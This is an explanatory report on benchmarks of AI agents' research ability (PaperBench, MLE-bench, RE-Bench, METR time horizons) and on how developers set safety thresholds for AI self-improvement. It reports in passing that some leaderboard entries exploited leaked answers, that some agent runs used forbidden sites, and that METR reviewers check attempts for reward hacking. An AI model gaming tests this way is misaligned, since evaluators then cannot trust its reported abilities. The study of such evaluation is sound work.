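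In PaperBench, agents may browse the internet but not look at the authors' code for the paper they are reproducing or at other people's attempts to reproduce it. A monitoring program searched the agents' logs for forbidden sites, and the team disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using them. When an agent finishes, the testers run its code on a fresh computer to tell real results from numbers copied from the paper.

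One of each paper's authors helped write a detailed marking scheme, or rubric, which the agent does not see. Each rubric is a tree that starts with the reproduction of the whole paper and branches into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller and smaller parts. Each branch ends in a single requirement that an agent passes or fails. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements. Some are about whether the agent wrote correct code, others about whether the code ran, and others about whether its results match the paper's.

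Each part of the tree has a weight that reflects its importance, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores beneath it. In an invented example, a paper introduces a training method and then tests what happens when part of it is removed. The method has a weight of 3 and the test has a weight of 1.

| Contribution | Correct code (weight 1) | Code runs (weight 1) | Results match (weight 2) | Score |
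|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method (weight 3) | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2/4 = 50% |
| Test with part removed (weight 1) | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1/4 = 25% |

The agent's total is (3 × 50% + 1 × 25%) / 4, or 43.75%, even though it has not reproduced any of the paper's results. Matching the results for the training method would raise its total to 81.25%. A score of 40% therefore does not mean that an agent can reproduce 40% of a paper's findings.

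Marking one attempt can take a human specialist tens of hours, so OpenAI's team used another language model, o3-mini, as the judge. For each requirement, the judge receives the paper, the rubric and the ten code files that seem most relevant. The team compared its marking with human marking of partial reproductions of five papers, and the judge had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's passes that were deserved, with recall, the share of deserved passes that the judge awarded. A perfect judge would score 1, and random marking scored 0.49.

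The judge disagreed with the human markers on about one requirement in six. Random mistakes should partly cancel out over hundreds of requirements, but consistent leniency toward a certain style of code will not. Using o1 as the judge raised the score to only 0.84 and cost $830 per attempt instead of $66.

### A rival in first place

In PaperBench's main experiment, which gave agents up to 12 hours per paper, a competitor's model beat OpenAI's best. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Many models stopped early, so the team also tried a scaffold that prevented them from doing so and told them to work in small steps.

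| Model | Developer | Basic scaffold | Scaffold without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | OpenAI | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 6.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 3.2% | not tested |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The second scaffold reversed the order of the top two. Starace and colleagues think its instructions happened to suit OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have come first again if their only change had been to stop it from finishing early. An Anthropic manager reading these results in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the company was level with OpenAI in this kind of work, but not that it was ahead.

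OpenAI did not need Anthropic's cooperation to make the comparison because it could pay to use Claude like any other customer. Usage limits did prevent it from testing the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers can therefore measure a rival's released models even if the rival publishes only its good results. OpenAI could have kept its findings private, but it published the test and the scores, which let others repeat the comparison with later models. Rivals cannot test unreleased models this way, though these matter most in a race to automate research because a developer can use a model internally before selling it.

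The team also recruited eight people who had machine learning PhDs or were studying for them, and let them use AI assistants. On three papers, the best of three human attempts at each averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. A typical participant would have scored lower. o1 led early on but made little progress after the first hour, and the participants overtook it after about a day. It could write a lot of code quickly but could not work out how to improve it. In 2025, this weakness kept every developer well short of the threshold.

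### OpenAI's reasons for publishing

Chan and colleagues wanted to help researchers understand what agents could do and to "increase transparency into acceleration risks at research labs". They expected fast progress and thought it was important to start measuring early. They believed a model that could solve a large part of MLE-bench could probably do many open-ended machine learning tasks. The PaperBench team also hoped to help people monitor and forecast AI's ability to do AI research.

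Both papers offer their tests for use under the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which tie each company's precautions to what its models can do. OpenAI therefore meant its rivals to run the tests too. If all three companies ran them in the same way, outsiders could check whether each was taking precautions at a similar level of model ability, and the companies would learn more about one another.

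In their statements on ethics and impact, both papers discuss how AI agents could speed up AI development. MLE-bench warns that agents able to improve their own training code could advance the best models much faster than human researchers can, and that developers might build models capable of catastrophic harm if safety work does not keep up. PaperBench adds that agents might refine the methods they reproduce, and that companies might release the resulting models with little time to assess the risks. Both papers also mention benefits, including faster research on AI safety.

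These warnings are about what capable agents might do. Neither addresses whether publishing the test could speed up the development of such agents, or whether it would help some developers more than others. The supporters of publication in 2023 had at least tried to weigh the first risk. OpenAI's silence is more surprising because it was giving the tests to its own competitors. It may have thought they would gain very little.

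This would have been a reasonable view of MLE-bench. The competitions were already public. An earlier benchmark, MLAgentBench, had used some Kaggle tasks, the company behind AIDE had its own collection, and another team released a similar benchmark at about the same time. A follower could have built something comparable without OpenAI's help, but OpenAI saved it the work of choosing the competitions, splitting the data and writing 75 grading programs. Others have since built training environments modelled on MLE-bench, so this saving had some value.

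PaperBench would have been harder to replace. Each rubric took several weeks to write and required help from one of the paper's authors, and the team found it difficult to train other people to write them well. A follower that downloaded the 20 rubrics received many months of skilled work for free. But 20 papers are very few for training a model, and OpenAI estimated that one run of o1 on all of them would cost about $8,000, plus about $1,300 for marking. This is a small sum for a company that trains large models but a serious obstacle for a university group. To reduce the cost, OpenAI released a version that marks only the code and does not run it, but scores on the two versions were only weakly related.

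### The papers OpenAI kept

OpenAI released the 20 PaperBench papers and two more for developing agents, but kept a held-out set of others "for internal use". It can use these private papers to check high public scores by its own models and, if it pays for access, by its rivals' models. A rival that wants to do the same must first spend several weeks on each new rubric.

The public part of PaperBench could help followers catch up, but the private part lets OpenAI judge more reliably who is making real progress. This would help OpenAI avoid wasting effort on changes that improve only the public score. The advantage is probably modest, since any large developer can pay specialists to write private tests, but it suggests that publication did not put everyone in the same position.

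MLE-bench had no comparable reserve of unpublished tasks, because all its competitions came from a public website. Its team suggested regularly adding new competitions to limit contamination.

### Who has led MLE-bench

Anyone can submit results to the public leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* code repository. The entries below held first place up to April 2026, with OpenAI's dates and scores. The leaderboard lists the launch result for o1-preview as 17.1%.

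| Date | Agent | Main models | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 17.1% |
| 14 May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 22.4% |
| 15 May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 (OpenAI) | 31.6% |
| 28 July 2025 | Neo | Undisclosed | 34.2% |
| 12 September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% |
| 6 October 2025 | Operand ensemble | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 39.6% |
| 10 October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 43.6% |
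| 10 November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex (OpenAI) | 48.4% |
| 7 December 2025 | Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 50.7% |
| 16 December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% |
| 27 December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 59.6% |
| 5 January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 61.3% |
| 3 February 2026 | Disarray | Claude, GPT and Gemini models | 77.8% |

Between September and December 2025, the lead changed six times among agents using models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. This looks like the convergence that a shared target might produce. OpenAI's models were far ahead when the benchmark launched, but within a year an agent using a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with fewer chips, was in first place.

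But the scores depend heavily on the scaffolds. Famou-Agent's score rose from 43.6% to 59.6% in 11 weeks with the same Gemini model. The leaderboard also doesn't include every developer's best effort. Anthropic's models are among the main models of only one entry added after the launch results, Disarray, which combined them with models from two competitors. Few people would take this as evidence that Anthropic was no longer competitive. The leaderboard is better evidence that many groups learned to build good scaffolds for Kaggle competitions than that the developers became equally good at AI research.

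Scaffolds could still help a follower, especially one that could copy them. The first three leaders released their source code. Of the ten that followed, only Leeroo did. The benchmark stayed public, and entrants continued to publish their scores and often described their methods in papers, but a competitor had to rebuild most of the leading agents itself.

OpenAI marks entries whose creators say that their agents used leaks in the tasks, including Disarray's record. In a competition about requests for free pizza, one column of the data gives away the answers. In another, about locating smartphones, some extra files make a perfect score trivial. OpenAI has put off fixing the tasks because this would invalidate earlier results, and plans a second version of the benchmark with separate rankings. Without the marked entries, the best score on the April 2026 leaderboard is 61.3%.

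*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has since reported medals in 70.7% of attempts with the usual 24 hours and 76.0% with 48. It calls the second figure the highest yet on the full benchmark, which is true only if Disarray's is left out. Before writing much code, the agent lists problems that may be holding back its score and possible remedies for each. It then tests one change at a time and updates its confidence in each remedy. On difficult competitions, it reached medal standard within five rounds of experiments, while an earlier agent, MARS, typically tried more than 70 versions of its program.

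Most of the team works at Google. OpenAI's test therefore gave researchers at one of its strongest competitors a problem to work on, and they published their solution for everyone, including OpenAI. They also drew on AIDE, MARS and other agents that people had built or tested on the same benchmark. Ideas can spread this way without anyone changing jobs or leaking secrets. But Google was already a leading developer, and a company with more engineers and chips may make better use of a published method than a smaller one.

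Scores are also easy to confuse because they are calculated differently. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72.0%, counting a competition if any of three runs won a medal. Google's 70.7% is a medal rate for the standard 24-hour test, so the two figures are not directly comparable. ScienceFlow's agent earned medals in 35 competitions within four hours and in 19 more over the remaining 20 hours. *Praxist* (2026) does not compare its results with the public leaderboard, because other teams ran their agents under different conditions. To judge a rival's position from these numbers, a developer would first have to check the number of runs, the time allowed and any use of leaked answers.

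### Slower progress on PaperBench

PaperBench scores have risen much less. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested an agent called AiScientist on all 20 papers. It scored 33.7% with GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and 30.5% with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the company's coding tool, Codex, scored 29.5%. The team used a newer judge, GPT-5.4, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the 2025 scores of 21.0% and 24.4%. They also predate GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

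GLM-5 scored 22.6% with OpenAI's basic scaffold. AiScientist added 11 points by dividing the work among several agents. They keep their plans, code and experimental records in shared files, so an agent that returns to a problem can read what earlier agents tried and why it failed. Without these files, the score fell by 6.4 points on PaperBench and by 31.8 points on the easiest 22 competitions of MLE-bench. AiScientist with GLM-5 cost about $12 per paper, compared with $33 for Codex.

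A follower's model with a good scaffold did slightly better than a leader's model with a general-purpose scaffold, for about a third of the price. This is a better example of catching up than the MLE-bench leaderboard, because reproducing a paper is closer to real research. But OpenAI had not tuned Codex for PaperBench, and a similar scaffold might have helped GPT-5.5 just as much.

The results also varied widely from paper to paper. AiScientist with GLM-5 scored 61.1% on a paper about a statistical method and 8.3% on one about reinforcement learning. An average near one third combines some work that the agent does fairly well with some that it can barely start.

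The slower progress on PaperBench fits the idea that a published test helps most when success is easy to measure. On MLE-bench, an agent can check each change against one number, whereas on PaperBench it must decide what matters in the paper without seeing the rubric. But PaperBench has also attracted far fewer attempts, partly because grading is expensive (about $832 for one full set of AiScientist's attempts). Its scores might have risen faster if more teams had worked on it.

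Researchers have since taken the same approach to other sciences. *PaperBenchX* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce claims from several disciplines. Like PaperBench, it requires a program that anyone can rerun and uses a hidden rubric. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asks agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the original models' performance across six tasks, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scoring differs from PaperBench's, but the result suggests the best models have become much better at reproducing research since early 2026.

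### What OpenAI reports now

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which reports on the model's abilities and the company's safety checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists five tests of whether the model can help improve AI. They include MLE-Bench Revised, a 72-problem version of MLE-bench, but not PaperBench. OpenAI kept the most informative of the original tasks and replaced those that were too easy or uninformative with competitions from 2025 and 2026.

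OpenAI introduced this set of tests with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The company wanted longer and more realistic tasks, and some of its older tests had become too easy or contained problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. OpenAI says the revised MLE-bench is closer to saturation than the original but gives more useful information.

The scoring has changed too. Agents may now submit up to three solutions and see how each does on the test data. OpenAI now ranks each solution against a set of strong AI solutions, produced with extra computing power, instead of against Kaggle's human competitors. The new score is much harder for other developers to reproduce than the original medal rate, because they would need the same problems and reference solutions.

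Two of the other tests are even less use to rivals. In one, the model looks for the causes of 41 real bugs that delayed OpenAI's researchers by hours or days, and GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of them. In the other, it writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware. These are probably better guides to whether AI is speeding up OpenAI's research than any Kaggle competition, but competitors cannot train on the company's private bugs or run the same tests.

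The remaining two allow more comparison. In one, the model tries to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In the other, PostTrainBench Lite, it has five hours to improve an existing model on a chosen benchmark. A Google team also tested its Pro² Agent on PostTrainBench and found that it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's Lite version has fewer tasks and half the time limit, so the companies' scores are still not directly comparable.

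## RE-Bench and company safety thresholds

RE-Bench tests agents on research engineering, the practical work of building and improving AI models. METR published it in 2024, and Google DeepMind has since used it to check whether its models are getting dangerously close to automating AI research. A high score can be a reason for the company to take more precautions, but it also shows its engineers that they have made a better AI researcher.

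### Seven tasks

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended tasks. In one, Optimise LLM Foundry, the agent starts with a program that takes 300 seconds to fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular purpose) and has to make the program faster. A human reference solution takes 94 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the time down to 47 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026).

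The tasks use different units, so testers convert the results to a common scale on which 1 matches the human reference. Google, for example, scores a time of 47 seconds as 2 because the human reference is 94 seconds. It then averages the scores across tasks, so an agent can average more than 1 while falling short of the reference on several tasks if it does very well on the others.

In *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compare RE-Bench with a dozen other tests of AI development. They credit it with giving agents plenty of freedom and making them build the main components themselves. But they rate it as only partly realistic and don't think it covers the whole process of developing an AI agent, from the first training of a model to managing the computers that serve it. An agent could beat the reference solutions on all seven tasks and still be unable to do much of a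 developer's research.

### The scores

In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* described RE-Bench as the company's early warning test for AI research ability. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 on it, and three months later Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27. Google judged both scores too low to trigger a warning.

METR has run RE-Bench on many companies' models, because the tasks are also part of the suite it uses to measure time horizons. It marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives success rates for 37 models from METR's records, including these:

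| Model | Developer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 62% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 44% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 5% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro matched the human reference on average in Google's tests but failed about two-thirds of the time in METR's. The two organisations may have used different scaffolds, and Google averaged solution quality while METR measured the share of attempts that reached a pass mark. A competitor that saw only Google's figure would probably overestimate the model.

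The ranking is also unreliable, because RE-Bench has only seven tasks and a problem with one or two of them can change a model's position a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has a lower success rate than the older GPT-5, and it is hard to believe that the newer model is worse at research engineering. Claude Opus 4.6's lead is too large to be explained by a problem with one or two tasks, but its score leaves almost no room for a later model to do better.

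Google doesn't seem to have used RE-Bench to advertise how it ranks against rivals in AI research. Its report on Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the model with Anthropic's and OpenAI's on 16 other benchmarks, including several coding tests, but gives the RE-Bench score only among the safety results, next to the previous Gemini's.

### A milestone for forecasters

The timelines forecast for AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, also used RE-Bench. It first estimated when AI would saturate the benchmark, then added time for abilities that RE-Bench barely tests, such as handling very large codebases and working without quick feedback. In the forecast, AI could replace a company's best programmers only after closing these gaps.

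If a success rate of 97% counts as saturation, AI had passed the first milestone by early 2026. The rest of the forecast depends on how long the remaining gaps take to close, which RE-Bench can no longer help measure. A list of these gaps is useful to forecasters trying to predict automated AI research, but a developer could also use it to decide what to work on.

### From public tests to private judgement

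By 2026 the leading developers were relying less on public tests to decide how dangerous their models were. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's research ability, some of them private, did not include RE-Bench. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because its most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one.

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model had reached the top of the tests the company had used to rule out dangerous research ability in earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said it could not. People who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but these researchers worked for the company that wanted to release it.

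Google still used RE-Bench in February 2026. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explained why the company may also use evidence of how much AI is speeding up Google's own research. For most dangers, Google has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to bring out a model's abilities. But it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its experience should be a good guide to how much AI can speed up that research.

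This kind of internal evidence is probably more informative than RE-Bench, but it makes companies harder to compare. A developer that trails Anthropic learns little about how far behind it is by reading that 16 researchers answered no.

Meanwhile, other researchers have published harder targets. Zhou and colleagues, some of them at NVIDIA, Amazon and Meta, released Singularity-Bench in November 2026. Its six tasks cover different stages of AI development, and each gives an agent four to 12 hours to build a system that competes with mature software made by people. One task is to train a language model from scratch, and another is to build the software that runs a model with 320 billion parameters.

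Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-made system on all six tasks in Zhou and colleagues' first results, with an overall score of 1.25. The other ten agents averaged 0.60. A company trying to catch up with Anthropic could see from these results which stages of development its own agents were worst at, but it would still have to find out how to improve them.

### Where each company draws the line

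The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each include thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research. All three companies worry that AI could improve faster than people can identify and control the dangers, but they define their thresholds differently.

| Developer | Safety threshold | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Protect the model with stronger security |
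| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Carry out security projects, log and check all critical AI development work, test models' behaviour and publish the findings |
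| Google, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Apply its third level of security and review the risks before deployment |
| Google, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Apply its fourth level of security and review the risks before deployment |

Of the three, only OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for an unconditional halt to development at a safety threshold for AI research. Google requires a written argument that a model is safe before releasing it or using it internally in high-risk ways, but not before continuing development.

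Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines doubled progress as two years of normal progress in one year. If a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, the combined gain is worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so a developer that achieved this in one year would have doubled its rate of progress. Doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to do this.

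If AI tripled a developer's rate of progress, the developer would probably cross Anthropic's safety threshold but might not reach OpenAI's Critical level, which requires either a superhuman AI scientist or progress at five times the 2024 speed. Google has not given a number for "substantially". Two companies with equally capable models could therefore report opposite results, and a competitor that read only the announcements might wrongly conclude that one was ahead.

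Looking only for AI that can replace researchers is also risky, because automation often changes the work instead of copying the worker, as Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) point out in *Measuring Data Science Automation*. Cities, for example, automated street lighting with electricity, not with robots that climbed ladders to light gas lamps. Measuring the overall speed of AI progress, as all three companies propose to do, should catch such changes. But the speed-up may already have begun by the time anyone can measure it, whereas a benchmark might have given some warning.

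### Moving thresholds

Anthropic has changed its definition of the AI research threshold several times. Its first policy, in September 2023, had a safety threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but none for AI research. Anthropic added an AI research threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

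In February 2026, soon after the survey about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version sets a much higher threshold, which is whether AI could replace the company's entire research staff, and has no separate level for entry-level work. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding precautions.

Anthropic revised the definition again in July 2026 to cover the case where AI speeds up research while other sources of progress decline. If progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI, and AI doubled it back to normal, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the safety threshold, because the overall rate has not risen and may not rise later. The company wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

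A company that can rewrite its own safety threshold can have good reasons to correct a poor definition, but it may also be tempted to raise the threshold as its models approach it. The reason Anthropic gave for its February rewrite was competition, not its models' scores. Still, a fixed public test would have made the effect of the change easier to see.

OpenAI moved in the other direction in April 2025, when it took AI self-improvement out of a broader category, "Model Autonomy", and gave it a category of its own because a sudden speed-up in AI research could be hard to track. In May 2026 the company published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, about its compliance with laws in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but no separate ones for self-improvement.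 OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so the company's commitment to halt is still in force, but as a policy that it can change.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter about pausing development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

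The company still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will very soon have, a model that crosses the safety threshold for AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It would then hold back development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level has strong safety measures. It would then delay until its own measures were at least as good.

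Whether Anthropic has promised to wait therefore depends partly on the size of its lead. If public tests helped a competitor cut a 12-month gap to two months, Anthropic's lead might become too small for the first promise to apply. A test could have the same effect without helping competitors. If several companies' models had near-perfect scores on a benchmark, Anthropic would find it harder to show that it had a large lead, even if it did.

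Better tests could also make Anthropic's promises more effective. To act on either promise, the company needs to know what its competitors' models can do, and it concedes that it will often lack this information. A reliable shared test could show that the leading developer had time to wait. RE-Bench can no longer do this for the strongest models, and neither can the private tests that have replaced it.

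The other two companies also take account of their rivals. Google recommends its highest level of security for fully automated AI research but says the whole field would have to adopt it. It may accept weaker security for a model if similar models elsewhere are no better protected. When OpenAI updated its framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to the news story *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

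Each of these policies is understandable for a company that fears falling behind. But under them, a careless follower with a comparable model could lead all three leaders to weaken their precautions. If a published test helped the follower build that model, the resulting harm could therefore go beyond what the follower itself did.

Google DeepMind's 2025 report also lists very unequal progress in automating AI research as a possible cause of international instability and concentrated economic power.

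### What developers did after high scores

Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro after their RE-Bench results, which was consistent with its framework because both scores were below its alert threshold. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google had given only a quick summary of its safety tests. The summary showed that the model now averaged better than the human reference, but not why this was still safe.

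If a model sets off the alert, Google will investigate how close the model is to the real danger point and prepare a response, which usually means more precautions. If Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from that point, it may raise the alert level instead.

Google's experience with other dangers suggests how this might work. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks. Google investigated, concluded that the model had not reached the danger point, and has kept extra protections in place for later models. With chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the danger point, but later decided that it had not. Google then revised its framework, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert, but Google kept its protections anyway. In both cases, the alerts led to safety work but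 did not keep the models off the market.

OpenAI's clearest example also concerns cyberattacks. Later in 2026, after releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had Critical abilities. It had reached that conclusion the day before. The announcement gave the public a fast warning about a dangerous ability, but competitors also learned from it that such a model was possible. By contrast, OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning that summer followed a security incident, not a test score.

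Outsiders have little power to check these decisions. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post from May 2026, notes that outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber dangers but not for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards it would need to resume development after reaching the Critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, finds that Google still relies on its own judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic requires an outside review if a model both crosses its safety threshold for AI research and has important information left out of its public risk report. METR has since examined whether the threshold has been crossed.

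### Shared caution or a shared goal

AI companies borrow safety practices from one another, at least in their published policies. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel to its own reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta's framework as an influence on how it chooses which risks to track. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, two years after the first one. California law now requires large developers to publish theirs.

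But only six of the 12 companies list AI research among the dangers they cover: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller company Magic. Meta does not, and xAI has a broader category for loss of control. None of the 12 is Chinese, although DeepSeek's models have twice led the MLE-bench leaderboard. All of these developers can use public tests of AI research to improve their agents, whether or not they have promised to act on the results.

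OpenAI's plan to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 is the strongest sign that a developer can pursue a capability it also considers dangerous. OpenAI's safety framework classifies fully automated AI research as Critical, its name for that level of risk. If OpenAI succeeds on schedule, it will need adequate safeguards by then, or it will have to stop just as it reaches one of its main research goals.

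OpenAI would probably have this goal without a safety framework or RE-Bench. Shared definitions may matter more to a developer that trails the leaders. It can learn from the leaders' frameworks what they expect to achieve, and it can use public tests to measure its own progress. It can do both without adopting the leaders' precautions, which would take money and time.

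## METR's time-horizon measurements

Safety thresholds are hard to compare, partly because each company writes its own and chooses its own tests. METR measures all the developers' models on one scale, the time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, and this chart has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

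A two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, though people sometimes take it to mean that a model can work alone for two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

### Timing people and testing models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Another seven come from RE-Bench and take about eight hours each. The other 66 take between one and 30 seconds, short enough to measure models from before 2023.

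| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster |

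METR based its human times on more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR excludes failed attempts, which made up almost half of people's attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks.

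METR then runs an agent on each task six times. A program scores every attempt, and METR sets a pass mark for tasks scored on a continuous scale. Human reviewers check suspicious attempts for reward hacking and correct the scores where necessary. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks for each model.

### From passes to a horizon

Models pass short tasks more often than long ones. METR describes this with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it in the following form, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's human time, here in minutes:

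log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α is larger for more capable models, and β is how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. METR chooses the α and β that best fit a model's passes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that a model can't gain much by being good at one kind of task, such as crosswords.

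At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and the horizon is 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are four to one, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so this horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at roughly 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter.

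GPT-5 is a convenient example. METR first put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. With an average β of 0.6, α would be about 4.26, and GPT-5 would have these chances of success:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 86% |
| 34 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 65% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 35% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 23% |

The formula gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 28 minutes. METR's actual figure was 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), so GPT-5's success rate fell slightly more gradually than the average model's as tasks got longer.

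By the same formula, GPT-5 would have a 99% horizon of 41 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it cannot measure them accurately. METR (2026) estimated that doing so would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, and that almost none of the tasks could contain errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

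A model's 50% success rate largely reflects a mix of tasks it passes consistently and tasks it fails consistently. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model passed every attempt at a given task or failed every attempt, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A research team therefore couldn't turn a 50% success rate into a near-certainty just by running the agent many times.

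### Three versions in 20 months

In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues compared 13 models released since 2019 and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months, possibly faster from 2024. If the trend continued, models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month of work (167 hours) sometime between late 2028 and early 2031.

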